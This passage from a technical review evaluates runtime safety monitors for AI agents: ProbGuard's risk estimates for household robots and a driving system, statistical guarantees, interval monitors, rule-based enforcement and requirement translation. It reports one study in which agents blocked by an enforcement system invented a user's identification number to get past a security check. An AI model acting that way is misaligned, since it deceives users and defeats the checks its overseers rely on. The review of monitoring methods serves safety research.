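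Re-prompting was a much better compromise, since it prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks. One run in seven was still unsafe, which may be too many for a robot that can start a fire.

These rates may not carry over to a newer model. A more capable agent might make better use of a warning. Its behaviour would also differ from GPT-4o-mini's, so a developer who changes the model has to record new runs and learn a new chain.

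### Warnings in a driving system

The second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Wang and Wei included it to show that the monitor does not depend on how the system makes its decisions.

Many traffic rules set a deadline. For example, when the light is green and the road is clear, the car must start moving within ten seconds. ProbGuard adds to the state a countdown that starts when the light turns green and resets when the car moves. If the countdown runs out, it enters an error state, so the deadline becomes an invariant, much like the valve rule for the water tank. The rules in the experiment required the car to stop within set times for yellow lights, red lights and traffic jams, and never to collide.

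The team learned each chain from 30 runs and measured how long before a violation the monitor gave its first warning. They also ran the monitor on safe drives from six scenarios to count false alarms.

| Scenario and rule | Warning at θ = 0.3 (seconds) | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
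| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe drives* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also flagged every safe drive, so that threshold can't distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones. The useful warnings are in the 0% column and range from nearly 16 seconds to a hundredth of a second. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to produce an estimate in this system, so the shortest warning would arrive too late.

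A correct estimate can still trigger an alarm on a drive that ends safely. If the true risk in some state is 40%, then 60% of drives that pass through it will end safely, and at θ = 0.7 the monitor should flag all of them. Setting θ = 0.3 avoided false alarms, but at that threshold the monitor raises no alarm until the estimated risk of a violation is above 70%.

The paper also compares ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that predicts how close the car will come to violating a rule, in units of speed or distance. At its strictest setting, REDriver warned earlier than ProbGuard (θ = 0.3) in three of the seven scenarios and later in two. A fair comparison would also need REDriver's false-alarm rate at that setting.

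For one left turn, ProbGuard estimated the collision risk for a slow-moving car at 47.15% when no vehicle with priority was ahead and 56.78% when there was one. Wang and Wei describe such estimates as well calibrated, but 30 runs are too few to justify this much precision. If 14 of 30 runs ended in a collision, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the collision rate would be 28% to 66%.

### What the theorem requires

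The paper proves a PAC guarantee for P_safe that applies once the recorded runs visit every state often enough. The experiments did not meet this requirement, so the household and driving results are measured rates, and the theorem does not cover the chains that produced them. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, Wang and Wei calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. They used 30, and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with realistic amounts of data rather than certify it.

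For driving, the paper gives a lower requirement of 185 to 1,016 runs, but the guarantee then covers only the property that the monitor checks, rather than any property of the same general kind. Hoeffding's inequality from the first section also gives 185 runs for estimating one failure rate to within 0.1. With 30 runs, it gives an error of up to 0.25.

Even an error of 0.1 is large for a monitor with a threshold of 0.9. An agent with an estimated P_safe of 0.9 might have a true value of 0.8, and therefore twice the permitted risk. To be sure that the true value is at least 0.9, the monitor would have to intervene whenever the estimate was below 1. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about a hundred times as many runs.

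The full guarantee is not achievable for driving because the car's state rarely changes. Apollo produces a state ten times a second, and most are the same as the one before. Suppose that in each step the car stays in its current state with probability 0.999, collides with probability 0.0003 and arrives safely with probability 0.0007. The overall risk of collision is then 0.0003/0.001 = 0.3. If the estimates for colliding and arriving were 0.0004 and 0.0006, the computed risk would be 0.4. An error of 0.0001 in each of these two probabilities therefore changes the computed risk by 0.1, a thousand times as much.

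The PAC bound accounts for this with a conditioning number, B, which limits how much the chain can amplify an error. The number of visits required for each state grows with B². In the household chains, B was between 1 and 481, because the robot moves steadily from one stage of a task to the next. In the driving chains, B was between 10 million and 100 million, so B² was at least 10¹⁴.

Part of this requirement comes from recording the same state repeatedly. In the example, the overall risk depends only on which change happens first, and 3 out of 10 changes are collisions. An analyst who recorded only the changes would need to estimate this proportion to within 0.1, which takes a few hundred observations at most. This shortcut doesn't work for rules with deadlines, because they depend on how long the car stays in each state.

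Wang and Wei instead stop adding 1 to the counts in the driving chains and use the plain frequencies. Any transition missing from the recordings then has probability zero, as in the TaxiNet chain. But a transition that never occurs in 30 independent visits to a state could still have a true probability of about 10%.

### When the states leave something out

More runs bring the estimated probabilities closer to the true ones for the chosen states, but they don't correct a poor choice of states.

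The stove example has this problem. Its third predicate records whether the robot has been away for ten minutes, so the chain uses the same state for every moment before that, and P_safe is the same after one minute as after nine. Suppose the robot really does return with probability 0.2 in each minute it is away. When it leaves, the chance that it will stay away for all ten minutes is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. After nine minutes, with one minute left, that chance is 80%.

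| Minutes away | True P_safe | P_safe from the chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

With unlimited data, the chain would still give 0.86 throughout. A monitor that uses it has to intervene either as soon as the robot leaves or not at all, so it can't detect growing risk, which is the purpose of a predictive monitor. Adding a countdown, as in the driving rules, would fix this. With θ = 0.7, the monitor would then let the robot run short errands and warn it after five minutes.

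Other omissions are harder to notice. The robot may come back quickly when it fetches a package and slowly when it carries groceries, but the state doesn't record which task it is doing. The chain then averages over both tasks, so its estimate is too high for one and too low for the other. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by an inadequate abstraction.

Language models make this problem worse because their next action depends on the whole text of the conversation. Two agents can be in the same kitchen with the same stove on, but only one has just read an instruction to go outside. A developer can test for such effects and add predicates, as with TaxiNet's correlated errors, but adding predicates leaves fewer recorded visits to each state.

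### Overestimating the risk on purpose

With little data, a chain built from a single estimate of each probability often underestimates the risk. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval. Their monitor receives sensor observations, which can be noisy, instead of true states. It reports the highest risk consistent with both the observations and the intervals.

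In the stove example, the data might show only that the robot passes the limit with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 per minute. P_safe while it is away would lie between 0.75 and 0.94, and a robust monitor would use the lower bound, 0.75. If θ = 0.8, that monitor would intervene, but one using the single estimate of 0.86 would not.

Skurka and colleagues learn the intervals from simulated runs. The software computes the lowest and highest risk for a set of test observations, then collects more runs from the parts of the model where the two are far apart. It repeats this until the average gap is small enough. On some benchmarks, this targeted sampling produced a noticeably better monitor from the same amount of data. On others, it made little difference.

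On a benchmark with two moving robots, a monitor based on single estimates underestimated the risk in almost half the test cases, usually by a small amount. The interval version almost always overestimated it. In another model, built to contain situations that rarely occur in the data, the single-estimate monitor sometimes classified high risk as low.

The learning method guarantees that the intervals approach the true probabilities with unlimited data, but the intervals may not contain those probabilities when learning stops, so the monitor can still understate a risk. Even that guarantee fails if the states leave out relevant information. When Skurka and colleagues hid some variables from the learner, the interval monitor understated some risks in a model of the game snakes and ladders, though less often than the single estimates did.

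Their monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate on a model with about 2,200 states, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for the version that gives single estimates instead of intervals. They did not test it on language-model agents. If a developer combined it with ProbGuard and recorded only 30 runs, the intervals would be wide, and the agent would probably complete even fewer tasks.

The monitor in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) also looks up results that a model checker computed in advance. But the researchers build most of the model from known equations of motion, as in the collision-avoidance analysis, and use data only for errors in perception and state estimation. They prove that the monitor's safety estimates are conservative if the model is conservative and the estimates of the current state are well calibrated.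 No equations describe how a language model will react to a request for help with groceries, so a model of an agent's decisions has to be learned from data.

### Fixed rules and models that keep learning

AgentSpec, an earlier system from the same group as ProbGuard, enforces rules that a developer writes, such as "do not leave the kitchen while the stove is on". It checks every action against these rules before the agent carries it out. It doesn't estimate probabilities and needs no recorded runs. If the stove rule is correct and AgentSpec can observe the stove, it prevents the violation with certainty.

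Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. They report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code agents and all hazardous actions by household agents, with milliseconds of overhead per rule.

Wang and Wei argue that fixed rules react too late and take too much expert work for each new task. The first objection is strong for collisions, since a rule against hitting another car doesn't help once the car can no longer stop in time. It is weaker for the stove, where a rule could send the robot back after eight minutes. The second objection also applies to ProbGuard, because an expert still has to define the unsafe state, the predicates and the possible transitions. This took about 200 lines of code for the household tasks and 250 for driving.

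ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than AgentSpec because it ends risky runs before the agent makes more calls. This lower token use is not evidence that ProbGuard is safer. Dantas and colleagues found no study comparing how ProbGuard and hard enforcement trade off safety against completion on the same tasks.

A chain learned in advance can also go out of date. The recorded runs were made without a monitor, so they contain no examples of what the agent does after a warning. Dantas and colleagues describe another 2025 system, AgentGuard, which avoids this by learning an MDP of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs. It applies probabilistic model checking to the MDP at run time.

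This approach can adapt when the agent or its surroundings change. But the model has little data at the start, and it can't estimate how often a rare transition happens until it has seen one. The model checker also has to run again whenever the probabilities change, which makes the monitor slower than one that uses a fixed table.

### Wrong requirements

All of these monitors depend on a correct definition of "unsafe". Developers would like a language model to translate their requirements into formal ones, but a translation can be grammatical and still wrong. For the stove, a formula might count ten minutes from when the stove was turned on instead of from when the robot left. The model checker would then correctly compute the probability of an event that the developer didn't mean to specify.

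Dantas and colleagues cite the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning, compared with 34.2% for the best fine-tuned model.

These figures don't measure how well current models translate safety rules, because GPT-4o is an old model and describing a whole planning problem is harder than writing one invariant. On a different test, of translation into temporal logic, accuracy was 44.4% without help and 86.1% when a person could correct the translation interactively, which still leaves about one translation in seven wrong. A simple check before using a formula in a monitor is to test it on a few recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

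### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

The loss of completed tasks in the household experiment also occurs with enforcement systems other than ProbGuard. Dantas and colleagues describe a 2026 study, *The Verifier Tax*, of agents that carry out transactions for users. The study's enforcement system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one route, the agents looked for another, for example by inventing a user's identification number to get past a security check.

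The study used two fairly small open-weight models, which might have completed few tasks safely even with nothing blocking them. The low completion rate therefore doesn't measure how much the blocking hurt performance, but it does show that the share of unsafe actions blocked is a poor measure of whether an agent is useful and safe.

Dantas and colleagues argue that probabilistic monitoring avoids this problem because it warns the agent and lets it choose another plan. The household results support this when the monitor re-prompts the agent, but not when it stops the agent, which reduced completion from 59.38% to 10.42%.

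Another way to limit the loss is to give the agent a permitted alternative. A system called Agent-C does this by applying constrained decoding to the agent's tool calls. In the results the review cites, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a scale from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine main claims in this field. They rated two claims "moderate" and seven "very low", the lowest rating, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the claims about ProbGuard's warnings, the PDDL translations and the tasks lost to enforcement, each based on a single study or benchmark.

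One person did the review's original screening, and a later check found eleven relevant papers that the screening had missed, including the one on AgentGuard. The review also gives ProbGuard's completion rate with re-prompting as 80.4%, but the actual rate was 47.74%, which is 80.4% of the original completion rate. It recommends ProbGuard partly for its PAC-style accuracy bounds, although the experiments used too few runs for those bounds to apply.

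The review describes ProbGuard as doing probabilistic model checking, but one appendix states that none of the included studies applies PRISM-style model checking to agent plans and suggests this as an extension of ProbGuard. ProbGuard's current text, revised for a conference in October 2026, confirms that it does use model checking, with PRISM computing P_safe from a PCTL query on the learned chain.
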